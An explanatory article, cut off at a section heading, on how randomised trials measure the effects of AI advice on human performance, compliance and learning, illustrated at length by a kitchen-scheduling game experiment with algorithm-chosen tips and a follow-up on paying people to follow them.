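# Randomised experiments on AI advice: performance, compliance and learning

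## What a randomised trial of AI advice measures

In a randomised trial of AI advice, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without suggestions from an AI system, then compare how well the groups do. People who receive advice still make the final decision, so a dermatologist may overrule a model's assessment of a mole, and a player may ignore an on-screen tip. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call advice the dominant way to combine predictive AI with human experts. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) covers trials of AI coding assistants, software that drafts doctors' notes and models that support clinical decisions.

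Randomised trials come from medicine and are slightly awkward to apply to advice. A patient only has to swallow a pill, but someone given advice has to read it, believe it and act on it, and may do all of that without learning anything. A trial can therefore measure whether the advice improves results, whether people follow it, or whether they perform better after it is withdrawn, and the findings on each can differ.

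### Random assignment

A simple comparison of people who use AI advice with people who don't can mislead, because the users chose to use it and might have performed differently anyway. Suppose the students who choose to use an AI tutor would have scored 70 without it, while those who don't use it score 60. Even if the tutor has no effect, its users will score ten points higher.

It helps to write this down. Let $Y(1)$ be the result a person would get with the advice and $Y(0)$ the result the same person would get without it. Nobody ever observes both. The average among users minus the average among non-users is then a sum of two terms:

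$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{users}] \;+\; \big(E[Y(0)\mid \text{users}]-E[Y(0)\mid \text{non-users}]\big)$$

The first term is the effect of the advice on its users, zero in the example. The bracket is the gap that existed anyway, which is ten. Assignment by coin toss makes the bracket zero on average, because a coin toss has no connection with ability, motivation or anything else about a person, including traits that no researcher thought to measure. A simple subtraction then does the job:

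$$\text{effect of offering advice} = \bar{Y}_{\text{advice}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{advice}}$ is the average result of everyone assigned to get AI advice, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$ is the average result of everyone in the control group, who were randomly assigned to get no AI advice.

Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so any single assignment can leave them unbalanced. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with four groups of 50 people. The groups' mean ages ranged from 39.9 to 41.3 and the share of men from 32% to 42%, but one group contained eight people who were out of work and looking for a job, while another contained one. Differences like these shrink as groups grow, but many trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16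 researchers who run trials of what people can do with AI, and the studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. If 110 people are split evenly into two groups and the success rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 19 percentage points either way, so a trial of that size can easily miss an effect that most people would call large.

The advice group's average includes people who never read the advice, and people who read it and did the opposite. It is tempting to drop them, but that undoes the randomisation. Those who remain have selected themselves, perhaps for being keener or more trusting, while the control group still contains both kinds of person. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, therefore makes the comparison of everyone as assigned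 the main analysis. It treats the effect among people who used the AI as a separate quantity. (The effect of following advice, meaning the change in result among people whose behaviour an incentive or offer changes, takes a further calculation.)

When a whole hospital or school shares one AI system that can't be confined to certain patients or pupils, *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) prescribes randomising sites instead of individuals. This makes the estimate less precise because pupils in the same school resemble each other. A trial in ten schools therefore gives much less information than one that randomises the same number of pupils individually.

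### Comparison groups

A trial measures an effect relative to a comparison group, so the choice of that group determines which question the trial can answer. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot, so the result of a Copilot study depends on which older tools the comparison group keeps.

| Comparison group | What its members get | Question the difference answers |
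|---|---|---|
| No advice | The task alone | Does the advice beat working unaided? |
| Usual sources | Whatever they would normally consult, without AI advice | Does the advice improve on help that people already have? |
| Human advice | A suggestion from peers or experts | Is the AI system a better adviser than a person? |
| Other AI advice | A suggestion from another system or method | Does this particular advice matter, or would any do? |
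| Active control | A similar activity, such as a chat on another subject | Does the gain come from the advice or from the activity around it? |

The control group gets no advice, or only its usual sources. An alternative-advice group gets advice from people or another AI, which lets researchers separate the value of the advice being tested from the value of getting any advice. A trial can include several comparison groups. In *Improving Human Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) had people manage a virtual burger kitchen and assigned them to see no tip, a tip from the researchers' algorithm, the tip that earlier players most often recommended, or a tip from a cruder algorithm. The group without a tip represents workers who have only their own experience, and the group with the human tip represents workers whose experienced colleagues pass on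 what they know. The cruder algorithm represents a firm that looks for frequent differences between workers' actions and the best strategy, without checking which differences matter.

The difference between comparing AI advice with "no advice" and with "usual sources" matters more than it may seem. A system that improves on no help at all may add nothing for someone with a search engine and a sensible friend, and most people deciding whether to adopt AI advice already have similar help. But a researcher who wants to know whether the content of the advice is useful at all gets a clearer answer by using people who work alone as the comparison group.

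In a trial with an active control, both groups chat with an AI system but only one gets advice on the matter under test, which brings the groups' expectations and attention closer to equal. Control patients in a drug trial can take a placebo, but Paskov and colleagues report that researchers often cannot hide the AI from participants, so that part of a measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that the control group work in the same interface with the AI features switched off, since otherwise the effect of a better-designed page might be counted as an effect of better advice.

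Participants in the control group can also cheat by getting AI advice on their own. Control patients in a drug trial probably have no way to get the drug, as one interviewee remarked, but anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. If the advice raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group gets equally good help elsewhere, the control group's success rate rises by five points and the measured effect falls to 15.

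### Separate groups, or one person before and after

In a separate-group design, such as the kitchen game, each person works under one condition and researchers compare the group averages. Measuring the effect this way doesn't change how people behave, but researchers can't tell what any particular person would have done without the advice.

In a before-and-after design, a person gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The idea comes from psychology, where Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995) introduced the judge-advisor experiment, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" only recommends. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design to study advice from several AI systems at once. Participants read a profile of a person, make an either-or prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point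 scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predict and rate again. Researchers can use the two answers to compute a switch rate (how often people who disagreed with the AI adopt its answer) or, for numerical estimates, the weight of advice (how far the estimate moves toward the advice).

People may improve on a second look because they have thought for another minute, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of advice unless people are also randomly assigned to a second look without it. Often the trial randomises something else. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave everybody advice based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants and randomised its label. Half the people saw the advice beside a picture of a person and half beside a picture of a computer. Claims about the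 label's effect therefore rest on random assignment, while claims about the gain from having advice at all rest on the weaker before-and-after comparison.

The larger problem is that asking for a first answer can change what people do next. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) deliberately used this request as one of several ways to make people think before accepting a suggestion. According to *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people in earlier experiments who answered first made more accurate decisions and accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the recommendation straight away. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before they see a language model's output, but leaves open whether this curbs harmful reliance or makes people hold on to their own mistakes. Either way, a before-and-after trial probably makes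 people look more stubborn than they are in ordinary use, where they often see the AI's answer before forming their own.

Differences in first answers can also distort the comparison between groups. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether people reject AI recommendations out of concern for how they look to others, and let them revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with it. If the treatment had made people try harder on their first answers, the two groups would have disagreed with the AI on different sets of images, and any difference in following the AI might have come from the images. The study therefore compared first answers as well, and found no significant difference in accuracy or response time. Any trial that looks only at disagreements needs a similar check.

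### Compliance and excess compliance

Compliance is the share of people, or of decisions, that match what the advice recommends. As a measure of influence it is close to useless alone, because people do many sensible things without a prompt. Suppose 80 of 100 advised people act as a tip says. That looks like an influential tip until one learns that 70 of 100 people in the control group, who never saw it, act the same way. Excess compliance is the difference:

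$$80\% - 70\% = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

In an earlier version of the kitchen study, *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), players followed the tip recommended by earlier players at a high rate when the kitchen lost a worker. But the control group did what the tip advised at a similar rate, so it mostly described what people were going to do anyway.

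Excess compliance is the share of people the advice won over minus the share it put off. Of the 100 advised people in the example, about 70 would have acted as the tip says without seeing it, and 80 did so after seeing it. The tip may have won over ten of the other 30 and put off nobody, or it may have won over all 30 and put off 20 of the 70, who suspected a trick or disliked being told what to do. A trial with separate groups cannot distinguish between these cases, or any in between, because nobody knows what each advised person would have done without the tip. Asking people for an answer before they see the tip would show how many changed in each direction, but it might also affect how they respond to the tip.

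The ten-point estimate is also imprecise with groups of this size. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true excess could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 22 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would be about four points.

### Results with the advice and without it

People's performance with AI advice cannot by itself show whether they have learned anything. For example, someone who gets six questions in ten right alone might copy every answer from a system that gets eight right. They would score eight with the advice, but six again the next day without it. A second person might study the system's answers and work out why they are right. They would also score eight with the advice, and would still score eight the next day without it.

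An unassisted test, given after the advice is removed, can separate learning from assisted performance. The control group has to take it too, because people improve with practice alone. In the kitchen game, players who received no tip still got faster over the rounds. The tip in that game stayed on the screen through the last round, so the final completion times that Bastani and colleagues report measure assisted performance, and evidence of learning has to come from elsewhere in the data. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* reports separate scores for the immediate benefit of the AI and for learning, each expressed as a change from a test that participants took beforehand.

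The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Advice that does the difficult part of a task may improve current results while removing practice that would have improved later ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists loss of skill among the harms that researchers should plan to measure, and warns that such harms may appear only after long use or once the tool is gone. A trial that ends while everyone still has the advice would not detect them.

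### Preregistration and performance pay

To preregister a trial, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data, stating the main outcome, the comparisons and the rules for excluding participants. If the advice has no effect, a researcher who tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result, and can then write the paper about that one. When a plan names the main outcome in advance, readers can detect such a change by comparing the paper with the plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would lower the 64% chance to about 10%.

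Performance pay gives participants a reason to care whether the advice is right. Participants on a flat fee gain most by finishing quickly, so they may accept whatever the system suggests or ignore it. Neither habit shows much about how people treat advice when the outcome matters to them. Bastani and colleagues paid a flat rate plus a relatively large bonus for finishing the game's rounds quickly. In a before-and-after design, the bonus must also depend on the answer given before the advice. Otherwise, participants have no reason to try until the advice appears, and it will seem to help more than it does. Vodrahalli and colleagues based their bonus on the answers from both stages and told participants so in the instructions.

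## Kitchen-game tips compared with no tip and with other tips

The kitchen experiment gave players either no tip or one of three tips, so it can show whether a tip helps and whether it matters which tip players get. The main account is the 2025 journal version of *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*. Players make a long series of linked decisions, and a tip covers only one part of a good plan. Because they have to work out the rest themselves, the game is well suited to looking for learning, but it also makes learning hard to prove.

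### Why waiting, or using a slow worker, can be best

The player runs a kitchen that has to make four burgers. A worker must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it, in that order. At each step of the game's clock the player hands subtasks to free workers, or deliberately keeps a worker waiting. The aim is to finish in as few steps as possible, and the three workers differ a great deal in speed:

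| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players see a typical time for each subtask, but they learn how long a particular worker takes only by giving that worker the subtask. Nothing in the game is random, so what a player learns in one round still holds in the next.

When a chopped burger is ready to cook and only the server is free, waiting for the chef can be faster, even though giving the server the burger feels productive. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the chef takes four, and while the server is cooking, no one else can plate quickly. The best possible play with all three workers takes 20 steps. In it, the server never cooks and at one point stands idle beside an uncooked burger, waiting to plate the first cooked one.

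In the harder version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the player manages four more rounds with the sous-chef and the server. The best possible result is 34 steps. If the server still never cooks, the sous-chef has to cook four burgers one after another, which takes 32 steps. Chopping the first burger adds at least two steps and plating the last adds at least one, for a minimum of 35. So the slow server has to cook to reach 34 steps, and in the best play the server cooks two of the four burgers.

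This reverses the habit that worked before, and people don't expect it. The researchers asked players who had only ever had a full kitchen to imagine it without the chef and choose the most useful tip. The most popular choice was that the server shouldn't cook.

### How the algorithm picks a tip

The algorithm starts from recorded games by people who played without a tip, 183 in the normal version (three rounds with a full kitchen) and 172 in the harder version. It searches for the tip that would have saved those players the most time.

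It first needs an estimate of the long-run value of each action. Here $s$ is a situation in the game (which subtasks are finished, and who is busy for how long) and $a$ is an action. The player loses one point per step. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the score a player would collect from situation $s$ onward by taking action $a$ and then playing perfectly, so it equals minus the number of steps still needed. There are too many situations to calculate this exactly, so the researchers trained a neural network to play the game well by trial and error. They then fitted a second model to predict, for any situation and action, the score the network would collect over the rest of the game.

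The next stage is substitution. A candidate tip $\rho$ consists of a condition and an action. The algorithm goes through the recorded games, and wherever the condition holds it replaces what the player did with what the tip recommends. Everywhere else it leaves the player's action alone. The algorithm then adds up the long-run values of the actions that result and averages the totals over the recorded games, which gives the worth of the tip, $W(\rho)$:

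$$W(\rho)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{games }i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\,a^{\rho}_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of recorded games, $T$ is the number of steps in a game, $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at step $t$ of game $i$, and $a^{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the action at that step after the substitution. The algorithm computes $W(\rho)$ for every candidate tip and keeps the one with the highest value. Suppose a recorded player leaves the server idle when the best possible finish is 25 steps away, and it would have been 22 steps away with the server cooking. A tip that has the server cook then gains three steps from that moment.

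It isn't obvious that such gains can simply be added up. They can because of an identity about delays. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score of a way of playing $\pi$, let $\pi^*$ be perfect play, and let $V^*(s)$ be the value of the best action in situation $s$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

A player's total delay is the sum of the delays from each move. Someone who makes one mistake that adds three steps and another that adds one finishes four steps late. Without the first mistake, they would finish only one step late.

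The algorithm scores a tip only on situations that the recorded players reached, although a player who follows the tip will reach others. Avoiding this problem would have required a separate experiment for every candidate tip, which would have been too expensive. The algorithm also assumes that everyone follows the tip exactly. On these assumptions, it predicted savings of 2.1 steps in the normal version and 1.8 in the harder one for players as a whole.

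The raw rules behind the tips concerned one worker, one subtask and one particular burger. People found them too fiddly, so the researchers merged them into instructions such as "server should cook twice". They dropped tips that applied in fewer than 10% of the recorded situations or contradicted the trained network more than half the time. They also used data from only the slowest quarter of the recorded players, whom they most wanted to help, though they got the same top tips when they used everybody.

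The baseline algorithm keeps the substitution but replaces the long-run value with a count. Let $C^*(s,a)$ be the number of times that action $a$ occurs in situation $s$ when the optimal player plays. The baseline tip is the one with the highest value of

$$W_{\text{baseline}}(\rho)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{games }i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}C^*\big(s_{i,t},\,a^{\rho}_{i,t}\big)$$

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) gives this rule in slightly different notation. The journal version omits the substitution, presumably by mistake, since without it there is nothing to choose between. The baseline scores tips higher if they make people play more like the optimal player, whether or not this saves time.

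### The four groups

The recorded players chose the third tip by vote. After their last round, they each picked the tip they thought would most help a newcomer from a list of 13 or 14, which included the algorithm's tip. The most popular tip got about 28% of the votes in each version. It would also have won if only the top 5% of players had voted, so weaker players' votes didn't change the result.

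The researchers then recruited new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to a version of the game and to one of four groups. Their preregistered main comparison was the number of steps in the last round. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2020), in *Learning Best Practices*, an early working paper on the experiment, give the averages to two decimals:

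| Group | Tip, normal version | Steps in last round (best: 20) | Tip, harder version | Steps in last round (best: 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 23.86 | None | 37.92 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.54 | Server should cook twice | 37.05 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 23.73 | Server should cook once | 37.53 |
| Baseline | Chef should chop once | 23.82 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.40 |

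These averages cover 1,317 people in the normal version and 1,011 in the harder one. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* reports that 2,025 people attempted the normal version and 1,965 the harder one, so the analysis leaves out 35% and 49% of them. The researchers excluded some people for failing an attention check or giving an invalid worker ID, which has little to do with the tips. They also excluded players for failing to finish rounds within 45 steps, which a tip can affect. If a confusing tip pushed weak players over the limit, dropping them would make the tip look better than it was.

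In the harder version, 244 people remained in the control group, 247 in the algorithm group, 249 in the group given the earlier players' tip and 271 in the baseline group. Chance alone could easily produce that spread, which is somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have dropped out of different groups. Analysing everyone as assigned would have addressed this concern better.

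The control group in the harder version wasn't quite a no-tip group either, because every group saw the algorithm's tip for a full kitchen, "chef should never plate", during the first two rounds, while the chef was still there. The researchers wanted everyone to learn the ordinary game quickly and in the same way. When the chef left, the researchers told players that the best strategy had changed, and the groups' screens differed only from that point.

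All four groups got the same early help, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the control group had a useful tip and then lost it, while the other groups already had some reason to take the game's tips seriously. The early tip may also have made the later one harder to accept, because players who keep the chef away from plating get used to relying on the server for it. The results might have been different for people who faced the short-staffed kitchen without any preparation.

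### How much the tips helped

In the normal version, the algorithm's tip saved 1.3 steps compared with no tip. Players without a tip took an average of 3.9 steps more than the best possible result, so the tip removed about a third of the avoidable delay. In the harder version it saved 0.9 of a step, or a little over a fifth of the avoidable delay. The algorithm's tip also beat both of the other tips in each version, and these differences remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The savings were well short of the 2.1 and 1.8 steps that the algorithm predicted, which is unsurprising because the prediction assumed that players would follow the tip perfectly.

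The appendix gives slightly different averages, and the researchers don't explain why. In those figures, the algorithm group needed 22.99 steps in the last normal round, which cuts the saving from 1.3 steps to 0.9. The saving in the harder version is 0.7 steps. The algorithm's tip still comes first in both versions, but its lead in the normal one is probably less certain than such precise figures make it seem. The earlier players' advice to leave some workers idle no longer has its tiny advantage over no tip.

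The other preregistered outcome, the share of people who played perfectly in the last round, looks far more dramatic. In the normal version 35% of the algorithm group reached 20 steps, against 24–29% in the other groups. In the harder version 19% reached 34 steps, while the journal version puts every other group below 1%. (The working paper has 1.1% for the earlier players' tip, which is two or three people.)

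In the harder version, it is accurate to say either that the algorithm's tip transformed performance or that it saved less than one step in 38. The descriptions differ because of where the cut-off for a perfect score lies. According to the researchers, nobody can reach 34 steps unless the server cooks twice, so anyone who follows the earlier players' tip and has the server cook once cannot get a perfect score. They may still come close. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri re-examined the records of the 247 people in the algorithm group. One participant, who had the server cook once in all four rounds, got down to 35 steps. The comparison of 19% with 1% shows that the algorithm's tip led some people to a schedule that almost nobody found without it, but the averages are a better measure of how much time the tip saved.

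Participants had a financial incentive to play perfectly. A round of 34 steps earned 75 cents, compared with 35 cents for 35 or 36 steps and 15 cents for 37 or 38.

### Why a correct tip made people slower

In the harder version, the group given the baseline tip took about half a step more than people with no tip. This wasn't one of the preregistered comparisons, but the gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The baseline tip is still correct, because the sous-chef plates two burgers in the best possible play.

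This advice is good only for a player who already does the rest right. In perfect play, the server spends 24 steps cooking, so the sous-chef has to help with the plating. An ordinary player has the server cook once and the sous-chef cook three times. The server then has time to plate, and does it twice as fast as the sous-chef. Taking the sous-chef away from the stove to plate two burgers therefore harms an ordinary player's schedule, even though it is part of the perfect one.

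The researchers' explanation is that plating comes late in the game, after most of the delay has happened, and that the baseline tip doesn't address cooking, the real bottleneck. The algorithm's tip addresses cooking directly, and following it gives players a reason to let the sous-chef plate. Consistent with this explanation, players given the algorithm's tip often began having the sous-chef plate twice without being told to, while those given the baseline tip didn't begin having the server cook twice. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline tip in the normal version, "chef should chop once", concerned one of the first moves and still didn't help.

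The trial compares individual tips very precisely, but I think it provides weaker evidence about the methods of choosing them than its sample sizes suggest. Each method supplied only one tip per version, so there are only two cases from which to judge whether choosing tips by long-run value works and choosing them by frequency doesn't.

The methods' lower-ranked choices show that the difference between them was small. The baseline's third choice for the harder version was "server should cook twice", the tip that performed best in the trial. The algorithm's second choice was "sous-chef should plate once", which does not match the best play. With a slightly different set of recorded games, the baseline might have picked the better tip and the algorithm the worse one.

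The algorithm's scoring also has a milder form of the baseline's weakness, because $Q^*$ measures an action's value on the assumption that the player does everything perfectly afterwards, which real players don't. One player in Lee and Sinchaisri's records followed the tip in the first round without the chef, needed 41 steps, and never followed it again. Another ignored it for two rounds and took 36 steps each time, then had the server cook twice and took 38 and 39 steps.

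### Good tips and acceptable tips

Lee and Sinchaisri report that in the harder version, participants followed the earlier players' incorrect tip more often than the algorithm's tip. Compliance with the incorrect tip stayed between 83% and 88% over the four rounds, while compliance with the algorithm's tip rose from 24% to 48%.

But the control group had the server cook once about as often as the group given the earlier players' tip, so excess compliance with that tip was close to zero. The algorithm's tip did change behaviour. If more than 80% of the control group had the server cook once, fewer than 20% can have had the server cook twice, so excess compliance with the algorithm's tip in the last round was around 30 percentage points or more.

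The group given the earlier players' tip finished 0.4 of a step faster than the control group (0.2 by the appendix's figures), even though the two groups did what the tip advised at similar rates. Perhaps the tip helped people plan around the server's one burger from the start instead of arriving at it by chance. The compliance measure records only whether the server cooked once, not when.

Compliance with the earlier players' tip in the normal version is even less informative. The researchers counted a player as strategically leaving workers idle if the player ever held back an available subtask while a worker was free. They couldn't tell whether a player was waiting strategically or just hesitating, and relied on the bonus for speed to discourage pointless waiting.

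The harder version still shows a tension between how good a tip is and how readily people accept it. Players had most reason to doubt the best tip, because they had just spent two rounds learning that the server is bad at cooking. According to slides for *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, an independent reader classified 23% of players' comments about the algorithm's tip as positive and 33% as negative, compared with 26% and 17% for the earlier players' tip. The earlier players' tip was milder, but it still annoyed some people. "It stunk honestly," one wrote. "The server takes forever to cook."

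The algorithm's tip did better on average because the people who followed it gained enough to make up for the many who didn't. But the researchers expect the more intuitive tip to do better when the best strategy is itself intuitive, or when it is so complicated that people can't carry it out even with a tip.

Disbelief wasn't the only reason players failed to use the tip well. Lee and Sinchaisri found that some players treated it as a rule, some took it as a nudge to use the server more, and some tried it once as an experiment. Many ignored it at first and came back to it when nothing else worked. One of these players took 38 steps in each of the first two rounds, then had the server cook twice and finished each of the other two in a perfect 34. But some people who believed the tip couldn't fit it into a working plan, and one player lost track of whether the server had cooked. In the last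 round, 48% of the group followed the tip and 19% played perfectly. Since perfect play requires following the tip, only about two in five followers got the whole schedule right. This suggests that raising compliance alone might not improve results much, which the researchers later tested by paying people to follow the tip.

Nobody in the main experiment knew where a tip came from, so differences in compliance reflect what the tips recommended and not their reputation. This also means the results don't show how people feel about advice from an AI. In a small pilot, the researchers told some players that an AI algorithm had chosen the tip, and found no significant difference in compliance or speed. But only 90 people completed the pilot, about 45 in each group. The margin of error on a difference in compliance is therefore around 20 percentage points, so the pilot could have missed a sizeable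 effect in either direction.

### Cross-compliance and what players learned

The researchers tested whether a tip teaches people anything beyond what it says by measuring cross-compliance, which means acting in line with a tip or rule that one was never shown. If the rule is correct, following it may be a sign of learning. People discover some rules by themselves, so the control group again serves as the comparison. For example, if 30% of people with a tip about cooking follow an unseen rule about chopping, and 10% of the control group do, the cooking tip seems to have led another 20% to the chopping rule.

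In the normal version, the measure barely distinguishes the groups, because all of them picked up most of the rules of good play. In the harder version, players given the algorithm's tip increasingly had the sous-chef plate twice, which was the baseline's tip. They also increasingly had the server chop only once, which is part of the best play, though no group saw it as a tip. The control group and the group given the earlier players' tip did little of either, and the baseline group mostly followed only its own tip. Only the algorithm group moved away from having the server cook once. The researchers conclude that players combined the tip with their own experience and discovered further strategies.

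The last of those findings adds nothing new. A server can't follow both the algorithm's tip to cook twice and the earlier players' tip to cook once, so agreement with the earlier players' tip has to fall as compliance with the algorithm's tip rises.

The other two are better evidence, but they aren't independent of the tip either. In their early working paper, Bastani and colleagues required that the unseen rule in this measure not overlap with the tip the person was shown. The journal version drops this wording, and the condition probably fails in the harder version of the game. Cooking two burgers keeps the server at the stove for 24 of the 34 steps, which leaves the server little time to chop and leaves plating to the sous-chef. A player could therefore follow both unseen rules just by obeying the tip and giving the remaining work to whoever was free.

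The tip alone can't explain the perfect scores, because most players who followed it still fell short of one. Perfect play also depends on the order of the server's first three jobs, on the sous-chef chopping when there is already a burger to cook, and on holding back one cooked burger until the last two are ready. The players who reached 34 steps had to work out all of this themselves, but the tip seems to have helped them, since almost nobody in the other groups reached 34.

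The experiment does not show whether players understood the solution, because the four rounds without the chef were identical and a player who found a sequence that worked could repeat it from memory. A round with six burgers, or with workers of different speeds, would have shown whether players understood that a slow worker can be worth using when cooking is the bottleneck. The tip also stayed on screen throughout, so there was no unassisted test like those used in later experiments in schools.

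The round-by-round averages suggest that the tip helped learning less than the researchers' summary implies. In the journal version, Bastani and colleagues write that the control group needed four rounds to match the algorithm group's first round without the chef, which would put the algorithm group three rounds ahead. The averages in their appendix show a lead of one or two rounds. The algorithm group averaged 38.19 steps in that first round, and the control group had reached 38.21 by its second. The control group's fourth-round average of 37.82 was close to the algorithm group's second-round average of 37.77.

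People with the tip did not improve much faster than the control group either. Between the first and last rounds without the chef, the algorithm group improved by 1.05 steps and the control group by 0.91. In the normal version, the control group improved slightly more, by 2.17 steps against 2.05. Each further step is harder to save as players approach the best possible result, so similar gains may mean that the group already ahead learned somewhat better. But most of the tip's average benefit appeared the first time people played with it.

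## Paying people to follow a tip

In the last round of the harder kitchen game, just over half the people who had the algorithm's tip still weren't following it. Bastani and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that gave people incentives to follow the tip, and checked whether they also finished faster. Because they assigned the incentives at random, the results can also be used to estimate how much time a person saves by following the tip.

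### The incentives

The follow-up, which the researchers preregistered, used only the harder version, with its four rounds without the chef. There was no group without a tip. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of five groups:

- Tip only: players saw "server should cook twice", as in the main experiment.
- Payment: in the first two rounds without the chef, players also earned the round's maximum pay if the server cooked twice. After that, pay depended on speed again.
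- Social message: the tip came with a note that it might look counterintuitive, but that most of the best players had adopted it and so reached 34 steps.
- Payment and message: players got both.
- Curriculum: players saw "server should cook once" in the first round without the chef, and "server should cook twice" in the other three.

The maximum payment for following the tip was five times what a player earned, on the main experiment's scale, for an ordinary finish in 38 steps. The researchers' appendix lists no condition on speed, so a player who followed the tip clumsily seems to have earned as much as one who followed it perfectly.

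According to the main text of *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, all the incentives, including the social message, ended after two rounds to avoid distorting the last two. According to the appendix, the message stayed on screen in all four. If the appendix is right, the last round shows what people do when payment has ended but they can still see the message.

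### More compliance, little change in speed

The researchers recruited 1,967 people and analysed the 1,496 who finished and passed the checks, about 300 per group. The table compares three of the groups with the tip-only group in the last round. The 95% margins are approximate and come from the reported test statistics.

| Group | Change in compliance (percentage points) | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
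| Payment | +18 (± 8) | 0.4 (± 0.4) |
| Payment and message | +13 (± 8) | 0.01 (± 0.4) |
| Social message | +8 (± 8) | −0.2 (± 0.5) |

The paper gives the compliance figures as percentages, but they must be percentage points. With 300 people per group and compliance near one half, the standard error of a difference is about four points. A rise of 18 points is about 4.4 standard errors, which matches the reported statistic of 4.43. A relative rise of 18%, say from 48% to 57%, would be about two standard errors.

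The group with the social message apparently got slower, since the paper lists its "improvement" as −0.2 steps. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction as evidence. Payment's effect on speed and the social message's effect on compliance both have reported p-values of 0.03. The more usual two-sided test would give 0.06 for each, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The p-value of 0.2 for the slower group is odder, because it fits only a test of whether the message made people slower. A test of whether it made them faster would have given about 0.78.

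Payment still had a clear effect on compliance two rounds after it stopped. The curriculum made no meaningful difference to compliance by the end. Based on players' comments, the researchers suspect that the intermediate step confused people and slowed their adjustment to the short-staffed kitchen. The intermediate step also left them one fewer round with the correct tip.

The researchers conclude that better compliance may not improve performance, and describe the gain from payment as "a mere 0.4 steps". That gain may not be disappointing if only a few people changed their behaviour to produce it.

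### From an incentive to the effect of following advice

Of 100 people in the tip-only group, 48 would follow the tip in the last round, at the main experiment's rate. Payment would raise that to 66. If payment never discourages anyone from following the tip, 48 people would follow it either way, 34 would not follow it even if paid, and 18 would follow it only if paid. The average saving of 0.4 steps per person is 40 steps across all 100. If payment affects speed only by getting people to follow the tip, those 18 people account for the whole saving, at about 2.2 steps each.

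This is the effect of following advice among people whose behaviour the incentive changes. In general,

$$\text{effect of following advice}=\frac{\bar{T}_{\text{tip only}}-\bar{T}_{\text{incentive}}}{C_{\text{incentive}}-C_{\text{tip only}}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is a group's average number of steps and $C$ is the share of the group that complies. Economists call the randomised incentive an instrument, or instrumental variable. The calculation avoids comparing followers with non-followers, because both the numerator and the denominator compare whole groups that chance created.

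For payment, payment with the message, and the message alone, the three ratios are

$$\frac{0.4}{0.18}\approx 2.2,\qquad \frac{0.01}{0.13}\approx 0.1,\qquad \frac{-0.2}{0.08}=-2.5$$

Taken literally, following the tip saves two steps, does nothing, or costs two and a half.

The main experiment provides a rough check, because chance decided who saw the tip and the tip can therefore serve as the instrument. Seeing the tip saved 0.7 to 0.9 of a step compared with no tip, and excess compliance was about 30 to 48 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 1.5 to 3 steps saved per follower, so 18 more followers in every 100 should save between 0.27 and 0.54 of a step on average. The payment group saved 0.4 of a step, which is about what one would expect if the extra followers benefited as much as the original ones.

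The researchers also write that any effect on performance is "smaller or noisier" than the effect on compliance. "Smaller" is hard to interpret because one effect is measured in steps and the other in percentage points. The extra noise is unsurprising, because finishing time also depends on every other move in the round.

### Why the three ratios disagree

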